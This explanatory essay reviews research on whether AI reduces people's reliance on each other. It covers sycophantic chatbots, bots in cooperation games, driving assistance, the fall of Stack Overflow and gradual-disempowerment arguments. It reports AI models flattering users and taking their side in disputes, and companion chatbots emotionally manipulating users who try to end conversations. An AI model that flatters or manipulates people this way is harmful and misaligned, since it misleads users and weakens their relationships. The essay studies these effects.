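A woman who talks to a chatbot during the week might still see her sister every Sunday. But if the chatbot always takes her side, her sister's questions may start to seem tiresome. Researchers who count visits or dinners would miss this change, so some have asked people how satisfying they find their contact with others and how willing they are to apologise after a quarrel, or have watched whether they still take turns.

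Much of this research concerns sycophantic AI systems. Their flattery matters most when people ask about other people, which also seems to be when it is most common. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations in which chatbots were most often sycophantic when giving relationship advice.

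### Expecting a friend to be harder work

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 adults in the United States in early 2026. They first asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. People wanted much more understanding (0.77 SD) and reassurance about their strengths (0.64 SD) from someone close to them than from an AI system. They wanted about the same amount of practical advice from both.

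In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with them, while the neutral version set out several points of view without taking sides. People rated the sycophantic version about half an SD higher for understanding and 0.73 SD higher for reassurance, but no higher for practical advice. Understanding and reassurance were also what people in the first study had mainly wanted from their friends and family.

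Before talking to the AI, 592 people in the third study named the person they would normally go to with their problem. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make this person understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.27 SD). Both effects were small, and slightly larger when the person was a friend or relative than when it was a partner. The researchers didn't check whether people later talked to the person they had named.

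### Three weeks of agreement

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. Three groups talked to an AI about personal topics four times a week for three weeks. One of these groups used the sycophantic version, another used the neutral version, and the third used a version that challenged their views. The fourth group had no AI conversations. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

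| What participants reported | Difference from the neutral group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with their contact with other people | −0.26 SD | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.05 SD | No |
| Preference for the AI over friends and family as a source of advice | +0.33 SD | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.18 SD | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 SD | No |

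On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with social contact at 5.51 and the neutral group at 5.70, a difference equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. Both groups were still fairly satisfied, and people with the sycophantic version were still slightly more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the AI. The effects on the study's main outcomes were no stronger among people with weak social networks, which is evidence against the idea that isolated people are especially vulnerable.

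Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because they compared their friends with the AI. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group this gap was 0.13 points, and in the researchers' analysis the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. How well people felt the AI understood them didn't explain the difference on its own. On this account, a friend can become disappointing without becoming less understanding, because the AI seems nearly as understanding and takes less effort.

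However, the gap partly measures how understood people feel by their friends. Someone whose friends had let him down that month would report both a smaller gap and less satisfaction, whatever the AI had said to him. The researchers randomly assigned the AI but not the gap, so their explanation is less certain than the drop in satisfaction. The drop is also somewhat tentative, because they had planned to treat satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome.

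Comparing two kinds of AI also can't show whether using AI at all makes people less satisfied with each other. The neutral version might have made people more satisfied, for instance by pointing out a friend's side of a disagreement. The group without AI could have helped settle this, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, and the researchers asked about social satisfaction in the weekly ones.

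The researchers found weak evidence that people who used AI had slightly better general wellbeing than those who didn't, whereas AI users in the French trial did worse. A weakness of both trials is that the comparison group had no task of its own.

Most chatbots probably fall somewhere between the two versions. Language models tend to flatter, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to run the neutral version's replies through a second step that removed affirming language. People may also prefer flattery when they have a choice. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

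### Are people slower to apologise?

A chatbot that takes its user's side in a quarrel could do more direct harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

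Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than the friends people would otherwise ask, so this doesn't show that chatbots flatter people more than their friends do. The models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are also no longer the newest.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a supportive or critical chatbot over eight turns.

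| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right, with the supportive reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether people thought a human or an AI wrote the reply | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live conversations, participants who had received support were less willing than those who had received criticism to repair the relationship, such as by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

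The smaller effect in the live conversations is the better guide to everyday life, because people were discussing their own relationships. But nobody knew who had been in the wrong. If a woman's flatmate had treated her badly, a chatbot that made her less willing to apologise might have been giving her good advice.

The supportive replies had about the same effect whether people thought a human or an AI had written them, so a friend who always says "you did nothing wrong" could do just as much damage. AI may be different because it offers this kind of support at any hour, to anyone who asks. People also rated the supportive replies as better and were more willing to return for similar advice.

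Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism and had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from flattery. The critical chatbot may have made people more apologetic than they would have been without any advice. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that this explains at least part of the effect. In their separate test with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic AI rather than a neutral one didn't make people blame the other person more or make them less likely to consider that person's point of view.

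The two results are also compatible because someone can refuse to apologise without blaming the other person more than before. He may now think the quarrel was nobody's fault. Cheng and colleagues had also considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took neutral replies as support. If the same happened in Ibrahim and colleagues' test, it could have hidden some of the effect of flattery. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because participants in their second study found the neutral version much less reassuring than the sycophantic one.

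### Can selfish bots make people selfish?

Nicholas Christakis, who directs the Human Nature Lab at Yale University, has long argued that AI will change how people treat each other. He worries, for example, that children who give voice assistants blunt orders will learn to talk to people in the same way. In *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (2023), he describes an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 groups played a game about sharing money. Over 60% of them were generous at first. He writes that a few selfish bots, which the players took for people, made the groups so selfish that they eventually stopped cooperating altogether. He described a similar result with "several thousand" participants in *How AI Will Rewire Us* (2019).

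*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes an experiment that put people in groups of 16 and connected each of them to a few others. In each of 30 rounds, players could keep their money or pay five cents per neighbour to give every neighbour ten cents. The bots either always gave or copied what their human neighbour had done in the previous round, and the paper reports no selfish bots.

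Even in groups without bots, the share of people who gave fell from 65% to 36%. Selfish bots might speed up this decline, but we can't tell by how much without results from a comparison group. Christakis may have had a different experiment in mind.

What the paper does show is that generous bots didn't stop the decline just by setting a good example. Bots that changed who dealt with whom had much larger effects:

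| What the bots did | People who gave in the first round | People who gave in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| Offered people new ties at random, or the chance to cut existing ones | 67% | 68% |
| Offered people new ties to generous players | 70% | 32% |
| Offered people the chance to cut ties with selfish players | 60% | 79% |

Introducing people to generous players backfired because selfish players could attach themselves to the generous ones and discourage them from giving. Cutting ties with selfish players worked, even when people knew which of their neighbours were bots.

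*Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) describes an earlier experiment that also placed artificial players in groups of people playing a similar game. Some of these players always gave everything they had. Their generosity spread to the people directly connected to them, but no further.

Most people don't use AI as a member of a group, so these games are only loosely related to asking ChatGPT for advice. They would be more relevant to an assistant that screens its user's messages or suggests whom to meet. If such an assistant steered everyone away from people who take more than they give, those who remained might become more generous to each other. But it might also exclude people who need more help than they can give only because they are having a bad year.

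### Driving assistance and taking turns

A driving experiment comes closer to how people use assistants, because the technology helped each person separately. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people worked in pairs, driving small robotic cars over the internet toward each other on a single-lane road. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly. A driver who left the road to let the other car pass slowed down by 75% and so earned less.

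Over ten rounds, the best solution for both drivers was to take turns giving way. Some pairs did all the driving themselves. Others had cars that automatically braked before a collision, steered off the road, or did both. Half of the pairs could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Type of car | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages allowed |
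|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers more time to decide, but one of them still had to give way, whereas automatic steering made the decision for them. When drivers could not message each other, automatic steering reduced how often one gave way to the other, from 35% of rounds to 5%.

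Suppose, for example, that a clear run is worth 10 to a driver and giving way reduces that by 4. If two drivers take turns giving way, each gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8. If both drive straight on, they crash and get nothing, so each has a good reason to give way sometimes.

Now suppose that the cars swerve automatically if neither driver gives way, which also reduces what each driver gets by 4. A driver who goes straight on gets 10 if the other gives way and 6 if the other doesn't. Giving way always brings 6, so it is never the better choice. Both drivers therefore go straight on, both cars swerve, and each driver gets 6 every round instead of an average of 8. Maya and Tom ended up worse off in the same way in the model of repeated favours.

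Incentives don't seem to be the whole explanation. In cars with both kinds of assistance, an automatic swerve cost more than giving way, so drivers could still earn the most by taking turns. Yet they rarely did, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues found that drivers with automatic steering seldom sent messages, perhaps because they felt no need to coordinate with the other driver.

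To test what happens when the assistance stops, the researchers had fifteen pairs drive five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. They report that the damage to reciprocity persisted after they switched it off, and Christakis adds that these drivers crashed more often. Five rounds is a short time to build a new habit, though, so the effect might have faded with more time.

Automatic steering did reduce crashes while it was on. The players were strangers who never met, and each version of the game had only 15 pairs. The difference between braking and steering may still be a useful guide to other kinds of assistance. An AI that helps two flatmates discuss the washing-up leaves them to reach an agreement. If it draws up a rota instead, they may get a fairer result but less practice at making concessions.

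### Less practice at giving

A conversation between friends rarely stays on one person's problems. A man who phones a friend about a difficult boss may hear that the friend's mother is in hospital, and then it is his turn to listen or offer a lift. If he discusses his boss with an AI assistant instead, he may get better advice, but he isn't called on to help in return. He gets less practice at helping, and his friend has less reason to think of him as someone who would help. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that fewer or shallower conversations could make people worse at seeing another person's point of view, but they leave this to future research.

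Some evidence suggests that helping others benefits the helper. A 2003 study by the psychologist Stephanie Brown and her colleagues followed 423 older American couples for five years. People who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die during that time. Receiving support made no difference once the researchers accounted for giving it.

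This may be partly because healthy people are more able to help. A woman with severe heart failure can't easily drive a neighbour to the shops, and she is also more likely to die. Brown and her colleagues adjusted for people's health, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

Experiments avoid this problem but usually test something smaller. In a 2008 study, Elizabeth Dunn and two colleagues gave 46 people a small sum of money and randomly assigned them to spend it on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier that evening. This suggests that giving can cause happiness, at least for a day, but the study didn't test the effect of being needed, because the participants were following a researcher's instructions and no one really needed them.

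Feeling needed is harder to test, because people who are needed usually also have company. The trial with first-year students didn't separate giving support from receiving it. Researchers could do this by asking some lonely people only to give support, others only to receive it, and a third group to do both. They would also have to account for the exhaustion that being needed can cause, as it does for many people who care for a sick parent.

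### Caring for a chatbot

One reply is that people can look after a chatbot too. Julian De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companion chatbots appeal to two separate motives: the desire for comfort when upset, and the desire to comfort someone else who is upset. They can prompt both because they talk as if they had troubles of their own. Replika users expected to mourn losing their chatbot more than losing a favourite app, game character or car, but less than losing a beloved pet.

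Companies can exploit this wish to give comfort. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. One chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages kept people talking longer, which is valuable to a company that makes money from time spent on its app.

De Freitas suggests that people might see less of each other partly because they give their care to a chatbot. For example, a widower who used to look after his wife may stay home instead of visiting his brother because he feels guilty about leaving a chatbot that seems lonely. If De Freitas is right, then among users who get equal comfort from a chatbot, those who feel more responsible for it should replace more of their human contact with it. Future studies could test this.

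Caring for a chatbot may give people some of what they get from caring for each other. The widower may feel useful and even get some practice at finding kind words. But the chatbot has no needs for him to meet. De Freitas calls companion chatbots reciprocal because they respond to what the user does, which is different from returning a favour. The chatbot would be just as available to the widower if he had never comforted it. His brother, though, might be more willing to listen if the widower had visited him after his operation.

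A pet doesn't return favours in this sense either, but a dog does need walks, and its owner may meet neighbours on the way.

An AI system that shows weakness can also encourage people to be kinder to each other. In *How AI Will Rewire Us*, Christakis describes an experiment in which groups of three people and a small robot laid railway tracks in a virtual world. In groups whose robot occasionally made mistakes and apologised for them, people talked and laughed together more, and consoled each other more often when one of them made a mistake, than in groups whose robot made only bland remarks. But these people sat around the same table, while someone who comforts a companion chatbot is usually alone with it.

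## From personal ties to institutions

The last step in the argument is that many small losses between individuals together damage groups and institutions. Online communities are the easiest place to look for this damage because they keep a public record of who asked for help and who gave it.

On Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, anyone can post a question and strangers answer it for free. Readers vote on the answers, and the page stays online for others with the same problem. This is generalised reciprocity, since the person who asks rarely repays the one who answers. People also answer because votes earn them a public reputation.

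### The collapse of Stack Overflow

In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, programmers posted 109,120 questions. In September 2026 they posted 969, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Yearly totals that PPC Land (2026) took from the site's own database show how quickly the questions disappeared:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the highest) | 2,183,926 |
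| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, to the end of July | 12,322 |

The two sources disagree about some months, and both omit deleted questions, but neither problem is large enough to matter here.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much of the early fall was due to ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen about 25% relative to the other sites. The average fall over the six months was 15% for questions and answers together and 10% for questions alone, though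 the 10% could be due to chance.

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used a different method and found that the site had lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic, by March 2023.

However, the number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each month had already nearly halved between its peak in March 2014 and the release of ChatGPT. Many programmers blame the way the site treated beginners. PPC Land mentions a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met with problems such as no reply, unexplained downvotes, or closure by a moderator.

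The earlier decline accounts for only a small part of the fall to 969 questions. Between 2014 and 2022, monthly questions fell by about 7% a year. By a rough calculation, if that rate had continued, programmers would still have posted about 82,000 questions in September 2026. At the faster rate of 2020 to 2022, about 15% a year, they would have posted about 58,000.

The site's culture may still have made the collapse worse. Programmers who had felt unwelcome had little reason to stay once an AI assistant could answer their questions without closing them as duplicates.

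### Who stopped asking and who stopped answering

Easy questions declined first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted a sample of questions about Python, a popular programming language, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

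The total number of questions had also fallen, to about 80% below its earlier trend, so people were not necessarily asking more hard ones. If Python questions fell as much as the rest, basic questions were about 96% below the number expected and advanced ones about 30% below. In a reply to predictions of the site's demise, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community mentions a survey in which developers reported asking more advanced questions. This may be true of the developers who stayed on the site.

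Many people used to join question-and-answer sites by asking basic questions. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a newcomer who asks a simple question, returns a week later with a harder one, and months later answers someone else's simple question. It reports a study by Junlei Du and colleagues of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In the communities where AI gives the best answers, the share of newcomers who were still active after a year fell by nearly half, while the number of committed regulars barely changed.

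Researchers disagree about who left Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues found that questions increasingly came from older accounts, which suggests that newer users had left. In the comparison with other sites, however, posts fell by 8% among first-time users, about 22% among people who had posted up to 100 times, and about 15% among the most experienced. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

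Some of these results are compatible. For example, someone may still post a first question but never come back, while an expert who used to answer five questions an evening now answers one. The disagreement about new users probably comes from the choice of baseline, since Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier.

### Good for each user, bad for the archive

Programmers who ask an AI assistant about a bug can harm Stack Overflow without meaning to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer would wait an hour for a public answer but can get one from an assistant at once. The public answer would later have saved 100 other people two minutes each, or 200 minutes in total. That is more than the hour's wait, but the programmer would do all the waiting and so asks the assistant.

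This is a loss only if the strangers need the public answer. If 90 of them can also ask an assistant, the post would save the other ten just 20 minutes between them, and the programmer is right not to write it. The loss depends on how often AI fails where a public answer would have helped. KIberblick points out that AI systems learned much of what they know about programming from such questions and answers, and that people now write very little of this material about new software. But this shortage hasn't stopped AI systems from becoming much better at programming.

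The company argues that its critics mistake a change in how people get knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. It has a point about the archive, which still holds roughly 24 million questions. It has also opened a version of the site where AI agents exchange solutions, but this does not replace the people who used to answer questions.

Helpers need questions worth answering and readers who will see the answers. When askers leave, some helpers do too, the remaining askers wait longer, and more of them try an AI assistant instead. The tea shops in Karnataka emptied in a similar way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, and they suggest that people gain less from answering when fewer others see their answers. Han and colleagues suspect that people are also less inclined to help when a machine can solve the problem.

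According to KIberblick, people in companies used to write up the solution to an unusual problem for the whole team. Now five colleagues may each ask an AI assistant the same question and get slightly different answers that no one else sees. Kirgis (2026) argues more broadly in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* that the more people can do alone, the more they give up by working together.

Stack Overflow shows that sensible individual choices can nearly empty a large community within four years. It is weaker evidence that losing personal ties damages institutions, because most of its users were strangers, and few lost friends when they lost a place where people helped each other.

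### Why Reddit and Wikipedia held up better

Burtch and colleagues also studied communities on Reddit, a large discussion site, that cover the same programming topics, and found no decline there. They attribute this to what they call social fabric. Stack Overflow focuses on exchanging information, whereas programmers also go to Reddit for each other's company, which ChatGPT can't replace as easily.

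A newer study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. It compared 26 Reddit communities where people mostly want facts or advice, for example about the law, money or a broken computer, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitters, where AI has less to replace. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. The margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. There were also too few AI-written posts to hide a substantial fall in human ones.

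The same researchers repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community had been growing at different rates all along. For instance, posts to communities where people ask questions out of curiosity fell by 18% after the release, but they had been falling at that rate for some time. The early estimates for Stack Overflow may include some drift of this kind, which is a good reason to be cautious about them, but drift can't explain a fall of 99%.

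The Reddit result has limits. The main comparison ends in May 2023, before most of the decline in Stack Overflow questions. The method could also reliably detect only falls of about 14% or more, so the 3.4% limit is tight partly because the estimate came out above zero. AI also doesn't always draw people away. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which AI summaries in Google's search results increased comments by 12% in the Reddit communities they covered.

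Wikipedia seems to have lost readers but not many editors. PPC Land reports that human visits fell by 8% in a year. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared twelve language editions and found no effect on the number of edits or editors, although readership may have grown less where ChatGPT was available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that the articles most similar to what ChatGPT writes lost readers relative to other articles, but its evidence on edits was inconclusive.

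One likely reason for the difference is that AI removes the need to ask other people questions, but Wikipedia's editors write without being asked. A retired engineer can keep improving the article on suspension bridges even if half its readers now get the same facts from a chatbot. If editors start out as readers, however, the effect on editing may only appear years later.

In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 25 years of edits to the English Wikipedia. Discussing articles and settling the site's rules, the work that holds Wikipedia together, has become a smaller part of what editors do compared with writing articles, and a shrinking core of editors does more and more of it. This problem began long before ChatGPT, and the researchers found little sign that AI had changed the trend.

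### When institutions need people less

A volunteer website has no taxes, police or salaried staff, so it may be much more fragile than a government or a court. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI could damage those larger institutions. It starts from the question of why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do.

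Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking or refusing to buy from a company. Institutions have also needed people to function, a reason that Kulveit and colleagues think is easier to overlook. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café serves customers because they have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. Governments that depend on taxing people's earnings have a reason to keep those people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs have tended to collapse eventually, because they still depended on those people.

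If AI does most of the work, this protection weakens. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose out to competitors that don't. A state that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others easier, since companies that no longer need many workers can spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. People might remain comfortable throughout, on a generous public income for example, while gradually losing their say in how society works. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food. The researchers say nobody has a plausible plan to prevent this.

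A state's dependence on its citizens is different from people's dependence on each other, which is the subject of the claim about AI and personal ties. A state can need its citizens' taxes even if none of them know their neighbours, and a government funded by oil may not need its citizens even if they are close to one another. AI could therefore weaken people's influence over institutions without weakening their friendships, or the reverse.

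Kulveit and colleagues expect states and companies to treat people much as Maya, in the model of repeated favours, treats Tom once AI covers enough of her needs.

Both kinds of dependence also matter when people try to put pressure on an institution. Nurses can win a strike only if the hospital needs them and they trust each other enough to walk out together. The hospital could ignore the strike if machines could do the nurses' work, or if each nurse suspected that the rest would turn up for their shifts. Weaker ties between people would thus make it harder for them to use whatever influence they had left. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could make such coordination harder, mainly by giving states more influence over what people think and do. They also list companionship among the roles in which machines may outcompete people.

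### Cooperation and dissent inside institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey connect personal relationships to institutions more directly, focusing on the rule of law, universities and the free press. They argue that such institutions last by adapting, and that they adapt because the people inside them cooperate, challenge each other and answer for their decisions. A newspaper, for example, is less likely to print a false story if a junior reporter trusts the editor enough to say that the source seems unreliable.

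Hartzog and Silbey think AI undermines civic institutions in three ways. It erodes expertise, because people who hand over their work stop developing the judgement to question the result. It cuts decisions short, so nobody has to weigh the reasons or defend them. And it isolates people, so colleagues have fewer chances to object. They conclude that current AI systems are a death sentence for these institutions.

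The third of these is the fourth link of the claim, applied to workplaces instead of neighbourhoods. Some evidence supports its first half. In one experiment, office workers were less inclined to consult a colleague after using AI. The second half, that courts or newspapers then make worse decisions, still has no measurements to support it. It also depends on how people use AI, since a reporter who asks it to find weaknesses in a story may bring more objections to the editor than before.

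Wikipedia is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. Its editors argued for years, sometimes heatedly, about how to handle AI-written text, and in March 2026 they decided to block it from the English edition. Under pressure from AI, the editors changed their institution's rules through the kind of cooperation and dissent that Hartzog and Silbey value.

### Will people push back?

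In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar point about gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that they improve on stories of a sudden takeover because they take the economy, politics and culture seriously, but says they treat technology as the driver of everything else. In them, each loss of influence leads to the next, and hardly anyone objects. Real societies also produce what he calls negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it.

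Jedlička argues that people react to what they think is happening, and not only to what is. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could. His "social singularity" is a sudden social upheaval set off by the expectation of very powerful AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. He therefore expects conflict, reversals and differences between countries, rather than the single steady decline that the gradual scenarios describe.

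This makes the gradual scenarios less certain, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection that people would notice and coordinate by arguing that the economic pressure on companies to replace people would also influence politics and public opinion. Resistance also takes organisation, so if AI weakens ties between people, it weakens some of the negative feedback that Jedlička relies on.

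Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators went on strike in 2023 over the company's policy on AI-written posts. A strike could change the site's rules, but it couldn't stop millions of programmers from individually deciding to ask their questions elsewhere.

### Law, impersonal trust and the Italian regions

Another objection to the fourth link is that modern institutions were built to work without personal ties. The bank in Blau's example doesn't need to know its borrowers, and a clerk should issue a passport as quickly to a stranger as to a cousin. Such institutions depend on impersonal trust, meaning confidence that strangers and officials will mostly follow the rules. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle argue that fair courts, police and public offices themselves create much of this trust. If they are right, good government could survive a decline in neighbourly favours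 and might even make up for it. The Indonesian villages fit this view, since television reduced the number of social groups there but had no measurable effect on local government.

The most famous evidence on the other side comes from Italy, which set up regional governments across most of the country in 1970. The governments had nearly the same powers on paper but worked in very different societies. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), Robert Putnam, Robert Leonardi and Raffaella Nanetti followed all 20 regions for about two decades. They scored each government on twelve measures, including how promptly it passed its budget, how many day-care centres it opened and how well its officials answered enquiries from researchers posing as members of the public.

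They also scored how civic each region was, using the number of sports clubs and cultural associations, newspaper readership, turnout in referendums, and how voters chose candidates. The two scores were closely correlated, at 0.92 out of a possible 1. Civic life predicted good government better than wealth did. Putnam traced the difference to the Middle Ages, when many northern cities governed themselves while kings ruled the south.

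Critics accept that the north had better regional governments but dispute the reason. Italy has only 20 regions, and most fall into either a prosperous, civic north or a poorer, less civic south, so many other differences between the two halves could explain the pattern. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow argued that Putnam had partly reversed cause and effect. Outside powers had governed the south for centuries, and after unification the Italian state treated it differently from the north. Bad government may have taught southerners not to trust each other or join groups.

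The study also tested something narrower than mutual dependence. Only one of its four civic measures concerned groups in which people meet, and none recorded whether people helped each other. Another measure lowered a region's score if many people there voted for a named candidate, which Putnam took as a sign that they were trading votes for favours. People in those regions often depended heavily on personal ties, but the ties were to a patron who could arrange a job or a permit rather than to equals. An AI assistant that explains how to apply for the permit could make such a person less dependent on the patron, and local government might improve as a result.

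Later research has tried to identify which parts of social capital matter for government. Comparing American states, the economist Stephen Knack (2002) found that governments performed better where people trusted each other, volunteered and returned their census forms. Performance was unrelated to how much people socialised or took part in associations. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that the quality of government depends more on whether people will do something for strangers than on how often they see their friends.

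Dense local ties can even help destroy a democracy. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied 229 towns and cities in interwar Germany. People joined the Nazi Party faster in places with more clubs and associations, where new members could recruit the people they already met every week. The link disappeared in German states with stable governments.

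## Whether it is a loss to need other people less

A man who no longer needs his brother-in-law's help with his tax return may miss the yearly visit, or he may be glad to avoid it. Even if AI does make people rely on each other less, deciding whether they are worse off requires a judgment about the benefits and burdens of needing each other, as well as data.

### The case that it is a loss

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that moral philosophers pay too little attention to how much people depend on each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* sets out the argument of his book *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), which runs roughly as follows:

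1. To live well, people must be able to judge what is good for them, instead of following whatever desire they have at the moment.
2. Nobody learns this alone. Parents teach it first, and later friends help by asking people to explain their choices.
3. Other people need the same help, so everyone also has to learn to give it.
4. People acquire the virtues this takes, such as honesty and justice, only in relationships in which they give and receive help.

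If MacIntyre is right, people who rarely need each other may become worse at living well, even if they never feel lonely. His argument applies more to someone who asks an AI assistant whether to leave her job than to someone who asks it for a recipe or help with a boiler. The assistant could question her reasons as a friend would, although many chatbots tend to agree with their users. But asking it gives her no practice at questioning a friend's reasons.

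In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay starts from the life of her daughter Sesha, who was then 40, couldn't speak, and needed help with everything. Disability campaigners have often fought for independence, by which they mean making their own decisions and having an assistant carry them out. Kittay admires what they have achieved but disagrees with this ideal. She argues that everyone depends on others in childhood and illness, and that some people, like Sesha, will never make independent decisions. A society that bases dignity on independence therefore denies dignity to people like Sesha and overlooks those who wash and dress them. Kittay concludes that we should make dependence dignified instead of treating it as a failure.

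She also mentions a study in which some teenage girls described dependence as the opposite of independence and others as the opposite of isolation. A girl who stops asking her parents for help because she has an AI assistant becomes more independent but also more isolated, and she may be proud of her independence without noticing the isolation.

Kittay's argument doesn't show that people should keep every need. She accepts that unjust institutions create many kinds of dependence that nobody should have to put up with. A blind man who uses AI to read his post isn't harming himself by no longer needing his neighbour to read it.

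In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich worried about people losing their natural ability to console, teach and heal each other. He argued that such help is plentiful as long as people provide it themselves, but that when a large industry offers something that seems better, people stop using their own abilities and the alternatives to the industry gradually disappear. He called this a "radical monopoly". For example, cars have a radical monopoly in a city whose roads and distances make walking impractical, whichever company makes the cars.

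Illich's clearest example is Mexican funerals. Families used to do almost everything themselves except dig the grave and bless the body, and the wake and dinner gave relatives a chance to settle quarrels. When funeral homes opened in the big cities, they struggled to find customers because people still knew how to bury their dead. In the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began selling complete packages. By the time Illich was writing, lawmakers were making some of the funeral homes' services compulsory.

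AI doesn't yet have a monopoly of this kind, because anyone can still ask an uncle about a boiler. It could come closer if the uncle has relied on an assistant for ten years and no longer knows the answer. Illich also noticed that many more people oppose cars than oppose driving them, since each driver thinks one more car makes no difference. The programmers who left Stack Overflow had a similar reason to think one fewer question wouldn't matter.

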